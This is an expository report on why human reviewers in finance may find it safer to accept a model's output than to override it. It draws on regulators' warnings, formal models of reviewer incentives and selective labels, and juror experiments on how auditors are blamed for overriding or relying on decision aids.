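# Human review of algorithmic outputs in finance: why accepting a model is easier than challenging it

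## What human reviewers do in finance, and why challenge may be harder than acceptance

Banks, insurers, auditors and investment advisers use human review as a control on statistical models. A model produces a number or a recommendation about a particular case, such as how likely a borrower is to default or whether a payment looks like money laundering. Before that output affects the customer or the accounts, a reviewer examines the case and must either accept the output, which means letting it stand, or override it, which means replacing it with a different decision.

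Human review adds little if the reviewer cannot, in practice, override the model. A reviewer may expect more blame for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance. Some errors recur across thousands of cases and look plausible in each one. People are also good at finding reasons for a conclusion they have already seen. In June 2020 the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, gave an early and clear warning that staff might follow an algorithm even when it is wrong (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*). The opposite worry is that people reject good advice because a machine produced it.

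### From score to decision

In an invented example, a baker asks a bank for €50,000 to replace his ovens. The bank collects his accounts, his application form and a credit bureau's record of his past repayments. It enters these into a model it has fitted to its old loans, which estimates his probability of default, *p*. The bank earns €5,000 if the baker repays and loses €45,000 if he does not. Its expected profit is 5,000 × (1 − *p*) − 45,000 × *p*, or 5,000 − 50,000*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.10, so the bank sets its cut-off at 10%. The model estimates the baker's probability of default at 12%, which means an expected loss of €1,000, so it recommends refusing the loan.

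A lender can let software decide the clear cases and send those near the cut-off, such as the baker's, to a person. The reviewer has the score, the documents and perhaps a list of the factors that weighed most. She phones the baker and learns that revenue dipped last year because a burst pipe closed the shop for six weeks. Lenders and economists use the term "soft information" for facts like this, which a person learns about a customer and which are not in the model's data. If she concludes from the call that the real risk is nearer 7%, the loan has an expected profit of €1,500 and she should override the model.

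If she grants the loan and the baker defaults, the bank has a loss and a file showing that she went against the model. If she accepts the refusal, nobody finds out whether he would have repaid, because a lender learns the results only of the loans it makes. This is the problem of selective outcomes. When the model recommends granting a loan, an override is safer for the reviewer, because it disappoints the applicant but can't lead to a default. The reviewer's exposure therefore depends partly on the direction of the override.

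In money-laundering control, software scans payments and raises alerts. An analyst closes each alert or passes it up, and the bank may then report the customer to the authorities. The analyst reviews only payments that triggered an alert, so she doesn't see launderers the model missed. Insurance claims review can have a similar limit. Dupont and colleagues describe filters that screen damage reports for likely fraud or policy exclusions. Claims that pass lead to a compensation offer, sometimes automatically, and claims that fail go to staff. The staff can approve a genuine claim that the filter rejected, but they cannot catch a fraudulent one that passed.

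An auditor reviews estimates, such as how much of a bank's lending will never be repaid. The bank's managers produce one figure, and the auditor's firm may have a model that produces another. If the two differ, the auditor must decide whether to press for a correction or set the model's figure aside. The true figure may take years to emerge. An investment adviser who receives a proposed portfolio from a model can pass it on or alter it, but the client also has a decision to make. Markets are so noisy that one client's return is very weak evidence of whether the adviser was right to alter the portfolio.

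### Checking a case and checking the model

In model validation, people who did not build a model test it as a whole. The baker's bank might take several thousand past borrowers who scored about 12% and check whether about 12% of them defaulted. The reviewer cannot do this from one file, because a 12% forecast is not refuted by whether a single baker defaults or repays. The validators, however, will never hear about the pipe.

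The division matters because models make different kinds of mistake. An obvious error, such as a debt recorded against someone who never had one, is visible in a single case. A systematic error is a mistake in the model's logic, code or data that recurs across many cases, each of which may look plausible alone. If the software drops the second income of every couple who apply jointly, each affected household looks a little poorer than it is, and a conscientious reviewer might go through fifty such files without noticing the error. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* cites a 2026 global survey, led by Cambridge researchers, which reported that with automation generally, "errors become harder to detect".

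One banking group in the ACPR's workshops had a fairly elaborate validation process for its credit-scoring models. It involved technical teams from the local business and the group, along with the compliance and risk management department. The group's Risk Committee had to approve every deployment, including patches to models already in use. Validation continues after approval, because applicants can change until they no longer resemble the people in the data the bank used to build the model. Someone has to keep measuring this change, which specialists call drift.

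Financial firms usually organize such checks into three levels of internal control, following the "four-eyes principle" that a second person should check the first person's work. Level 1 checks take place within the business units that do the work. Managers of those units handle level 2, except in more complex firms, where separate control teams such as compliance do so. Level 3 is internal audit, which periodically checks that the other controls work. The reviewer of the baker's loan works at level 1. Reviewers of money-laundering alerts work at levels 1 and 2, and one algorithm in the ACPR's workshops sent the riskiest alerts straight to level 2.

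Dupont and colleagues add that the people who use an algorithm's output should be neither its designers nor the team that monitors it. This protects independence, but it means that a reviewer who begins to suspect the model is wrong about joint applicants cannot fix it herself. She can override the files in front of her and tell another team, but any fix depends on that team listening to her. Bank supervisors expect what they call effective challenge, in which informed, independent people with enough influence question a model and get it changed. The loan reviewer may well know enough to question the model but lack the influence to get it changed.

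Both kinds of check came under criticism in 2026. Regulators warned in May that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and other content. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, put more weight on responsibility for the whole process in which a firm uses the technology. Industry participants had told the Bank in February that traditional validation frameworks were also under strain, as Jakubowski reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026).

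### The ACPR's statement of the problem

Dupont and colleagues begin by arguing for keeping people in the process because human experts can spot an algorithm's obvious errors, which also helps its performance and stability. Staff who are responsible for the quality of a process must therefore stay independent of the machine. For systematic bias and drift, they suggest AI as an additional means of checking. They do not claim that a person reviewing cases one by one would find such errors.

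Giving a person the power to validate decisions may make them liable, especially when they contradict the algorithm. Staff may respond by always following the algorithm's results, even wrong ones, "rather than engaging their liability by rebutting them". This is the responsibility asymmetry, in which a reviewer expects more blame for wrongly overriding the model than for wrongly accepting its output.

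The document makes this argument in two versions. The main text refers to liability, which is a legal matter, while the summary refers to a stronger *feeling* of responsibility. A reviewer whom no court would hold liable may still dread the conversation with her manager after the baker defaults. The document also gives no example, where it makes the argument, of a reviewer who suffered consequences for an override.

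Their other concern is the explanation that accompanies an output, which a reviewer may write or amend. Suppose the baker scored badly mainly because of his trade and his postcode, and the reviewer, after looking through the file, writes "declining revenue". The statement is true and the baker can understand it, but it has little to do with his score. Dupont and colleagues warn that explanations can depart in this way from the factors that drove the output, so that the algorithm's deficiencies stay hidden. They advise against letting staff write explanations at all. Constructing reasons for a model's output after seeing it, whether or not those reasons drove the output, is called rationalisation. A reviewer may do this while sincerely believing that she has found the reason.

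The paper also argues that a reviewer needs to understand what lies behind a decision in order to counter it, but its suggestions on who should receive which explanation are hard to reconcile with this. It grades explanations on a scale from 1 to 4. Grade 1 covers what the algorithm is for and how it behaves from the outside, grade 2 covers why it produced a given result, and grade 4 is enough to replicate it. For alerts that may lead a bank to freeze a customer's assets, the paper suggests grade 3 for the auditor and only grade 1 for the analyst who handles the alert. The reason given is that the algorithm adds no risk at that point *if* the analyst works exactly as before. That is a large assumption, given that the paper also predicts that people will change their behaviour around a machine.

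The ACPR measured none of these effects. It drew on meetings and technical workshops with a few volunteer firms, covering money laundering, credit models and the sale of home insurance. In the more technical workshops, data scientists from the ACPR and the firms examined source code and models. This was a good way to learn how the systems work, but it was poorly suited to measuring how often tired analysts accept bad alerts. The argument about blame is best read as an informed suspicion, which the supervisor published for public comment.

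### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong model output when the reviewer had the means to detect the error. If the only sign of the error is in a database that the reviewer cannot open, the process has failed, but she has not over-relied on the model.

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and search less for evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias does not call the baker, because the score seems sufficient. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is as good as human advice. A reviewer with this tendency trusts her own impression of the baker over a forecast with a better track record.

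Automation bias leads to too few overrides and algorithm aversion to too many. The responsibility asymmetry also leads to too few, but for a different reason. Automation bias affects what the reviewer believes, whereas under the asymmetry she may be quite sure that the model is wrong and still accept its output, because acceptance is the safer decision to have on file. Training her to be more sceptical would not change this.

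A firm cannot tell which problem it has from override rates alone. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 10 decisions. If the first overrides exactly the 10 wrong ones, no errors remain, but if the second overrides 10 that were right, there are now 20 errors. To tell these reviewers apart, the firm has to know the right answers, and in lending many of them are unknown because lenders see repayment only on the loans they make.

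### How often a person still decides

The latest figures for Britain come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), by the technology news site DIGIT, reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators caution that changes in the sample and the scope limit the comparison.

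The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, software that can carry out tasks with some independence. About 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

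These are shares of firms, and one firm can fall into several categories, so they do not measure the share of AI uses that involve a human decision. The closest source for that is still the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), in which 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI uses had some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

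A person does not necessarily review the other 98%. An AI use can be less than fully autonomous because it runs on fixed rules, or because it only drafts documents and makes no decisions. Neither survey counts how many individual outputs reviewers look at or how many they override.

The surveys show that many firms have a limited understanding of the systems whose outputs they are supposed to check. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partially understood their AI, largely because outside suppliers had built it. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35%, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

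## Theory: when accepting the model is the reviewer's safest choice

The ACPR's argument about blame does not establish which overrides would disappear or how much a firm would lose without them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model that can be used to answer both questions. Its examples are mostly judges deciding on bail and doctors deciding on tests, but the model also fits lending.

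### The extra cost of a mistake made against advice

A lender can make two mistakes. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs it the profit on the loan, c_I. Lending to someone who defaults costs it c_II. If the reviewer puts the probability of default at *p*, lending has an expected cost of *p* × c_II and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_I. She should lend as long as the first figure is no larger than the second, which means as long as

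*p* ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

The baker's bank stood to gain €5,000 or lose €45,000. In units of €5,000, c_I is 1 and c_II is 9, so the formula gives the bank's cut-off of 10%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty that only the reviewer bears. If she lends when the model recommends refusing and the borrower defaults, the penalty is Δ_II. If she refuses when the model recommends lending and the borrower would have repaid, it is Δ_I. She bears no extra penalty for a mistake she shares with the model or for an override that turns out well.

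Suppose Δ_II is 10 and Δ_I is 2. When the model's output is "refuse", the reviewer's expected cost is 19*p* if she lends and 1 − *p* if she refuses, so she lends only if *p* is at most 1/20. When the output is "lend", her expected cost is 9*p* if she lends and 3(1 − *p*) if she refuses, so she lends if *p* is at most 1/4.

| Model's recommendation | Reviewer's extra cost | She lends up to | Estimates at which her decision costs the bank money |
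|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | None |
| Refuse | Δ_II = 10 | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Lend | Δ_I = 2 | 25% | 10% to 25% |

With Δ_II at 10, the reviewer who put the baker's risk at about 7% after her phone call now refuses him, although she believes the loan is worth €1,500 to the bank. She may also approve a loan against her own judgment. Suppose the model recommends lending to a florist, and the reviewer learns that the hotel that buys half the florist's flowers is about to close. The reviewer puts the risk at 20%, which means an expected loss of €5,000, and still accepts the recommendation.

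The reviewer's estimate already includes what she has learned from the model's recommendation. A model trained on thousands of old loans provides information she lacks, so she is right to think worse of an applicant it recommends refusing. The bank loses money only because her threshold moves as well.

### Which knowledge gets lost

A reviewer with these incentives still acts on very strong evidence. If she finds that the baker has €200,000 in a savings account pledged to the bank, she may put his risk at 1% and override without much worry. The burst pipe is weaker evidence. It would change the right decision but leaves real doubt, so she keeps it to herself. Much soft information is probably of this middling strength.

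McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the firm's expected loss never falls as either Δ rises, and they argue that the damage is greater in noisy decisions, where any choice may well turn out wrong. If the extra costs are high enough, the reviewer overrides only when she is sure. A recommendation can then be worse than none, because a well-informed reviewer ends up following a model based on little information.

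The reviewer should still correct an obvious error despite this pressure. If a debt on the file plainly belongs to somebody else and the baker is otherwise certain to repay, she can override without risking a mistake. But she may still accept the error in a variant of the theory where every override has a fixed cost *d*, whether or not it turns out well. The cost might be an hour of paperwork or an awkward request for a manager's signature. When the algorithm recommends refusal, the reviewer now lends only if *p* is at most (1 − *d*)/10. A cost of 0.5 gives the same 5% threshold as before. With a cost above 1, she refuses even a borrower she knows will repay. Removing blame would not change this reviewer's decisions, but shortening the paperwork might.

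McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why Δ might exist. One is institutional. A bad outcome invites scrutiny, and a decision that went against advice is harder to defend. They expect the penalty to be smaller for overcautious decisions, which often leave no visible mistake. In lending, Δ_I should therefore be small. With Δ_I at zero, the reviewer refuses the florist at 20%, as the bank would want. If this is the main source of blame, the missing overrides will mostly be refusals that reviewers should have turned into loans. Experiments, including those with jurors in the next section, can test whether people really blame overrides more.

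Their other reason is psychological and applies even if no manager or court would punish the reviewer. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, holds that people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. If the model's recommendation is the reference point and losses count λ times as much as gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. With λ at 2, the reviewer accepts a default risk of up to about 5% when the model recommends refusing the loan and up to about 18% when it recommends lending. The ACPR paper did not settle on either legal liability or a feeling of responsibility as the explanation. If the psychological explanation is right, reviewers could override the model too rarely even at a firm that promised never to punish an override.

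### Why withholding borderline recommendations can help

A recommendation to refuse someone with a 12% predicted risk gives the reviewer little information, because 12% is close to the cutoff. Yet it exposes her to the same Δ_II as a recommendation to refuse someone with a 60% risk. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider letting the algorithm answer "don't know" in the middle of the range.

Suppose the bank hides every score between 8% and 13%. The reviewer sees only that the baker is a borderline case, so she starts with an estimate of about 10%. The phone call, which earlier lowered her estimate from 12% to 7%, now lowers it from 10% to about 6%. She has no recommendation to defy, so she uses the bank's own 10% threshold and lends.

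Hiding scores also makes some decisions worse. Suppose the model scores an applicant at 13% and the reviewer learns something mildly reassuring. If she saw the score, she would put the risk at 11% and correctly refuse the loan. Without it, she puts the risk at about 8% and lends, at an expected loss of €500.

The two effects can be compared using one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples. The machine has a signal M and the human has a separate signal H, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of a bad outcome is (M + H)/2, and the two mistakes cause equal losses. The designer hides the score when M is within ε of one half. For moderate values, hiding the score removes a loss of εk²/2, where k = Δ_II/(2 + Δ_II), and creates a new loss of ε³/3. The benefit grows in proportion to the width of the hidden range and the harm grows with its cube, so hiding scores helps only if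 the range is narrow enough. With Δ_II at 0.5, the best policy is to hide scores between about 43% and 57%, which removes roughly a quarter of the loss that Δ_II causes. Hiding everything between about 38% and 62% would leave the firm no better off than showing every score.

If Δ is zero, hiding a numerical score only removes information. But when the reviewer sees only "lend" or "refuse", adding "don't know" gives her more information, so it can help even if Δ is zero. A firm that keeps to two recommendations can get part of the benefit by issuing less often the one she is afraid to override. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under some technical conditions and for small values of Δ, a rise in Δ_II should lead the designer to recommend refusal in fewer cases.

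Some experimental evidence supports designing recommendations around the person who receives them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. All the engineering applicants were good hires, but the sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

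Participants with no algorithm got 69.5% of decisions right. Those who received the algorithm's best guess about every applicant got 76.2%, no better than the algorithm alone. The figure rose to 78.8% when the algorithm gave no advice about two of the five personality types. The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that gave advice about every applicant, but whose designers had fitted that advice only to the sales and communications applicants, assuming that people would hire the engineers anyway. A version that combined both approaches scored 80.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the best. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the combined version, making one mistake in 25, so its complexity may have lowered real participants' accuracy.

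These results support tailoring advice more clearly than withholding it. They also provide little evidence about blame, because participants earned a bonus if a randomly chosen decision was right and faced no penalty for going against the algorithm.

Withholding uncertain predictions may also have side effects that the theory leaves out. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the usual assumption that people decide as if unaided when an AI abstains. In their study of 259 clinicians, hiding doubtful predictions undid part of the harm from inaccurate ones but increased false negatives. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises a fairness problem with the example of a lender who receives an uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag. The lender may accept a biased refusal despite the flag, or may refuse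 an applicant correctly predicted to be low risk because of her own prejudice. The benefit of handing borderline cases back to people therefore depends on how well they judge those cases.

### When errors are rare, overrides can do more harm than good

A reviewer who doesn't fear blame may still be right to accept almost every output. Suppose she checks 1,000 files with yes-or-no outputs, of which 20 are wrong. She is fairly skilled, flagging 70% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones, and she overrides whatever she flags.

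She corrects 14 of the 20 original errors, but she also overrides 5% of the 980 correct outputs, which adds 49 errors. With the six that remain, the total rises from 20 to 55.

If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, she corrects 0.70*e* of all outputs and spoils 0.05 × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *e* = 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. Below that error rate, her overrides do more harm than good if all mistakes are equally harmful. At an error rate of 2%, she would have to flag fewer than about 1.4% of the right outputs to do more good than harm, which is hard for someone who reads files all day.

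Her errors and the model's may not cost the same. Her 49 bad overrides outnumber the good ones by 3.5 to 1, so she still reduces the total cost of errors if each model error costs more than 3.5 times as much as each of hers. That could easily be true if the model's errors send money to criminals and hers only delay honest payments, but it could just as easily be false.

Only 14 of the reviewer's 63 flags, or 22%, are correct. If she learns this and starts to ignore her doubts, her record will look the same as that of a colleague who is afraid of being blamed. Encouraging the colleague to speak up might help the firm, but encouraging the reviewer to do so would make things worse unless she also became more accurate.

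In McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model, the reviewer knows how much her own evidence is worth, so she overrides the algorithm only when doing so improves the expected result. The model can explain why reviewers fail to make useful overrides, but not why they make overrides that can be expected to worsen the result.

### Twenty errors that nobody can see

The analysis is different if the 20 errors have a common cause. Suppose the software drops the second income of couples who apply jointly, as in the earlier example, and 40 of the 1,000 applicants are such couples. The output is still right for 20 of these couples, because the remaining income is enough, and wrong for the other 20. The bank divides the files evenly among 20 reviewers, so each gets 50, including two from couples, one of them with a wrong output.

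Each reviewer has the same skill as before. In a week she flags, on average, 0.7 wrong outputs and about 2.5 right ones, which leaves her with roughly three doubtful files. Perhaps one comes from a couple, while the others might come from a taxi driver and a recent graduate. She has no reason to single out joint applications, and even if she did, two such files would not prove anything.

When all the flags are pooled in one table, they show that reviewers have flagged 15 of the 40 couples (14 wrong outputs and one right one), or 37.5%, and 48 of the other 960 applicants, or 5%. If couples were flagged at the same 5% rate, the chance of 15 or more flags among them would be less than one in a billion. The pooled flags are overwhelming evidence that couples differ from other applicants, even though no individual reviewer could interpret the data.

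Pooling also changes how reliable a flag is. Across all files a flag is correct 22% of the time, but among couples it is correct in 14 cases out of 15. Reviewers who knew this could cut the errors from 20 to 7 by overriding the software only for flagged couples, though repairing the software would be better.

This depends on reviewers recording their doubts, and many systems may record only their decisions. Suppose that fear of blame leads reviewers to act on only one doubt in five. The table of overrides then includes three of the 40 couples and about ten of the 960 other applicants. A result like the one for couples would occur by chance about once in 130 comparisons. A validator who checks several hundred groups by trade, postcode, branch and so on would expect to find a few such results where nothing is wrong. So abandoning an override can affect more than one baker's loan, because it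 also removes a piece of evidence that the model has a fault.

### Refused applicants leave no evidence

Validators can also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did, but the bank only sees repayment outcomes for the loans it made, so this comparison can miss a fault that causes refusals. If a couple is turned away because of a missing income, the mistake never appears in the bank's figures. Researchers usually call this problem *selective labels*. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out that it also arises with defendants whom a judge keeps in jail and candidates whom a firm does not hire.

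The missing share can be large. In the consumer-lending data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the lender funded 44.9% of applications, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. If the lender had funded every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 0.9%, if all the other applicants had repaid, to 56%, if none had. The observed outcomes alone do not narrow this range. Lenders narrow it with assumptions, usually that refused applicants would have behaved like funded ones with similar records.

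When a reviewer grants one loan and refuses another because of what she heard on the phone, two applicants with identical records may differ in ways the data do not show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases like this, where outcomes are missing and the human knows things that were not recorded. Without further assumptions, its methods generally give a range of possible answers about whether an algorithm would outperform the human. A single answer requires, among other things, that the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing, and human review can undermine that assumption. The soft information that justifies having a reviewer therefore also makes it harder to measure whether she helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that tests on the available data measure a model's error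 only for the people whom past decisions approved.

### A reviewer who never learns whether the model is better

Seeing only some outcomes also affects what the reviewer learns. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies a person who supervises a machine over a long series of cases. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, and she updates her opinion as results come in. But she learns whether the machine was right only when she acts, such as by ordering a biopsy or, in finance, granting a loan. When she doesn't act, her opinion stays the same.

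In a hypothetical example, a good model would recommend lending to 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. A poor model would recommend lending to 80% and 40% of these groups, respectively. The reviewer follows the poor model for 100 applicants, 90 of whom would repay. She grants 72 loans that are repaid and four that default.

Each repaid loan multiplies the odds that she has the good model by 0.9/0.8, an increase of one eighth. Each default halves them. If she began with even odds, they are now about 300 to 1 in favor of the good model. The best evidence against it is the 18 sound applicants it turned away, but she never sees how they would have done. If she could see this for them and for the six bad risks it rightly refused, the odds would be about 155 to 1 that her model is the bad one.

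De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this mistake can be permanent. When the share of cases in which acting is right exceeds a certain level (about 75% with these numbers), a person with a poor model has some chance of coming to trust it completely and some chance of discovering that it is poor. The outcome depends partly on early luck. If a few defaults come first, she starts to rely on her own judgment and makes some loans that the model would have refused. When those loans are repaid, she learns what the model was getting wrong. A reviewer who fears blame for such loans won't make them, so the two problems can reinforce each other. Accepting every refusal protects her from blame and also keeps her from learning that the refusals are bad.

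A different failure appears when acting is seldom right. Suppose the good model now advises an analyst on money-laundering alerts, 10 in every 100 alerts involve launderers, and every investigation establishes the truth. The model recommends escalating nine of the launderers and 18 innocent customers. Each innocent customer she investigates halves her odds that the model is the good one, while each launderer raises them by only an eighth. The 72 innocent customers it rightly cleared don't affect her odds, because she never investigates them.

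Her trust therefore falls, and she begins to follow her own judgment. She then investigates some customers whom the model had cleared, sees that it was usually right, and regains her trust, and the cycle starts again. de Véricourt and Gurkan show that below another level (about 57% here) she goes back and forth forever, even though her machine is better than she is. To an outsider this would look like algorithm aversion. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from their business school, ESMT Berlin, stresses that persistent overriding need not come from a built-in mistrust of machines.

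Part of this result comes from how the reviewer learns. She ignores how often the model recommends action, although that frequency is a clue to the model's type. She also treats the model as fixed, but a bank may replace it every year or two. "Forever" is a mathematical limit, and a real reviewer may change jobs long before she reaches it.

### How far the assumptions carry

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) assume that the reviewer and the firm agree on the cost of each mistake and differ only over Δ. If they also disagree about the cost of mistakes, Δ can be useful. For example, a loan officer paid by the number of loans she makes may care too little about defaults, and fear of overriding a recommended refusal would then bring her decisions closer to the bank's interest. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the reviewer understands what the recommendation means. If she takes a 12% risk of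 default to mean that the borrower will default, changing how she is blamed for mistakes would not correct the misunderstanding.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to override a model instead of accepting it. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who want their manager to think they are skilled. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm and unskilled workers forecast worse, so the firm wants only skilled workers to override it. But if only skilled workers did so, every override would prove skill, and unskilled workers would start overriding too.

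In one of Weitzner's examples, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers should always defer to the algorithm, but in equilibrium they do so in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. The average worker is right 58.5% of the time, less often than the algorithm alone.

The two theories are compatible because they describe different workplaces. In Weitzner's theory, the manager sees both forecasts and eventually learns who was right, whatever the worker chose. That fits an analyst who predicts company earnings better than a loan officer, because no one learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Workers might therefore override the algorithm too often where results are public and they must prove their worth, and too rarely where only one kind of mistake ever comes to light. This is a guess based on comparing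 the two theories, and neither tests it.

These models don't establish how large the effects are. The figure of 10 for Δ_II is invented, and with a Δ_II of 1 the threshold would have fallen only from 10% to about 9%. People may also resist the pressure better than the theory suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when its estimate of the risk was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

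## Experiments on blame: how jurors judge auditors who override a decision aid

Most experiments on whether people blame a failed override more than a failed acceptance come from auditing. Investors who lose money after an auditor approved false accounts can sue the audit firm for negligence, and in the United States a jury may decide whether the auditor took reasonable care. Researchers give people a short summary of such a lawsuit, vary one detail of how the auditor worked, and compare the judgments.

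### A reliable aid makes an override look worse

The most direct test comes from Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002), published in *The Accounting Review*. Actual jurors read about a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. The auditor had worked without a decision aid (a tool that recommends a judgment), relied on the aid's recommendation, or overridden it. The researchers also varied how reliable the aid was.

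When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who had no aid. They held an auditor who relied on it less responsible, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. Both effects push an auditor who is worried about blame towards accepting the aid's recommendation. When the aid's reliability was low, using it had virtually no effect on jurors' judgments.

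The jurors may have been judging fairly. If an aid is usually right, an auditor needs a good reason to go against it, and a failure is some evidence that she lacked one. But jurors see a biased sample of overrides. Suppose an auditor overrides a reliable aid ten times, each time for a good reason, and is right eight times. Nobody sues over those eight, so a jury could hear only about the other two.

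Most overrides that reach court are also ones in which the auditor was less cautious than the aid. An auditor who ignores a warning and approves bad accounts may be sued, whereas ignoring a reassuring output and demanding more work mainly annoys the client. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for the less cautious override, which in lending would be granting a loan the model recommended refusing.

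Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, had already suggested how such a penalty could arise. Audit firms adopted decision aids partly to have a standard they could defend in court, but a plaintiff can then point to every departure from that standard.

In an experiment by Rufus, 226 qualified jurors considered a lawsuit against a tax practitioner. Following the aid again lowered liability and overriding it raised liability, but this time the aid's reliability made no difference. This is worse for reviewers, because they could be penalized for overriding even an unreliable aid.

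Following AI advice may offer similar protection in medicine. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports on a study of 2,000 American adults, which suggested that doctors who follow AI advice about a drug dose may face less liability than people commonly think.

### When relying on the machine brings blame

Other experiments seem to contradict Lowe and colleagues, because jurors blamed auditors more when a machine had done part of the work. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied software that checks a client's records and often flags many exceptions. Jurors judged the auditor more negligent when AI chose which exceptions to follow up than when members of the audit team did. They thought the auditor who used AI had done more to cause the failure and could more easily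 have foreseen it. Their judgments were harshest when AI made the choice and no professional standard covered the technique.

The kind of task also matters. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* (2022), jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI carried out an audit procedure than when people did, especially if the procedure was complex. Jurors trusted the AI approach less, which accounted for the effect. In the two experiments in *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* (2021), relying on technology raised liability only when the task was subjective and the auditor had missed fraud by the client's managers.

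Technology can also help the auditor's case. In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020), 800 people eligible for jury service read the transcript of a fictional trial in which a pension fund sues the auditor of a shipping company. The auditor had tested either a sample of the company's transactions or, using data analytics software, all of them. Overall, negligence judgments did not differ between the two methods. But when the auditor had declared the company's internal controls sound, participants judged the auditor more harshly for sampling than for testing every transaction. When the auditor had warned that the controls were weak, the method made no difference.

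Jurors may accept a machine for counting and matching but want a person for judgment, especially when somebody may be lying. This would reconcile the findings, and it fits an earlier result that the same paper describes. Jurors viewed software that tests every transaction as favourably as traditional sampling and more favourably than predictive modelling.

These later experiments do not reverse the result in Lowe and colleagues, because they compare a machine with people doing the same work, and no auditor in them overrides either. They test whether relying on a machine protects the auditor from blame, but not how jurors would have judged her if she had rejected its output.

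| Situation | Blame for overriding | Blame for relying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable audit aid | Higher | Lower | Lowe and colleagues |
| Less reliable audit aid | Little change | Little change | Lowe and colleagues |
| Tax aid, whatever its reliability | Higher | Lower | Rufus |
| AI selects exceptions | Not tested | Higher | Olvera and colleagues |
| Subjective task and management fraud | Not tested | Higher | *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* |
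| Objective task | Not tested | No change | *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* |

In a hypothetical case, jurors rate an auditor's responsibility at 50 out of 100 if she worked without an aid, 65 if she overrode one and 35 if she relied on it. Relying on the aid is then 30 points safer than overriding it. If the task is subjective and the client's managers are committing fraud, the rating for relying might rise to 60. Relying would then leave her with more blame than working without an aid, but still 5 points less than overriding. Overriding becomes safer only if the rating for relying exceeds the rating for overriding, which may itself fall when jurors think the aid was unsuited to the task.

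My best guess from the table is that a reversal would occur when a decision aid of doubtful reliability makes a subjective judgment, no professional standard supports its use, and it misses a deception. No experiment has yet compared an override with an acceptance under those conditions.

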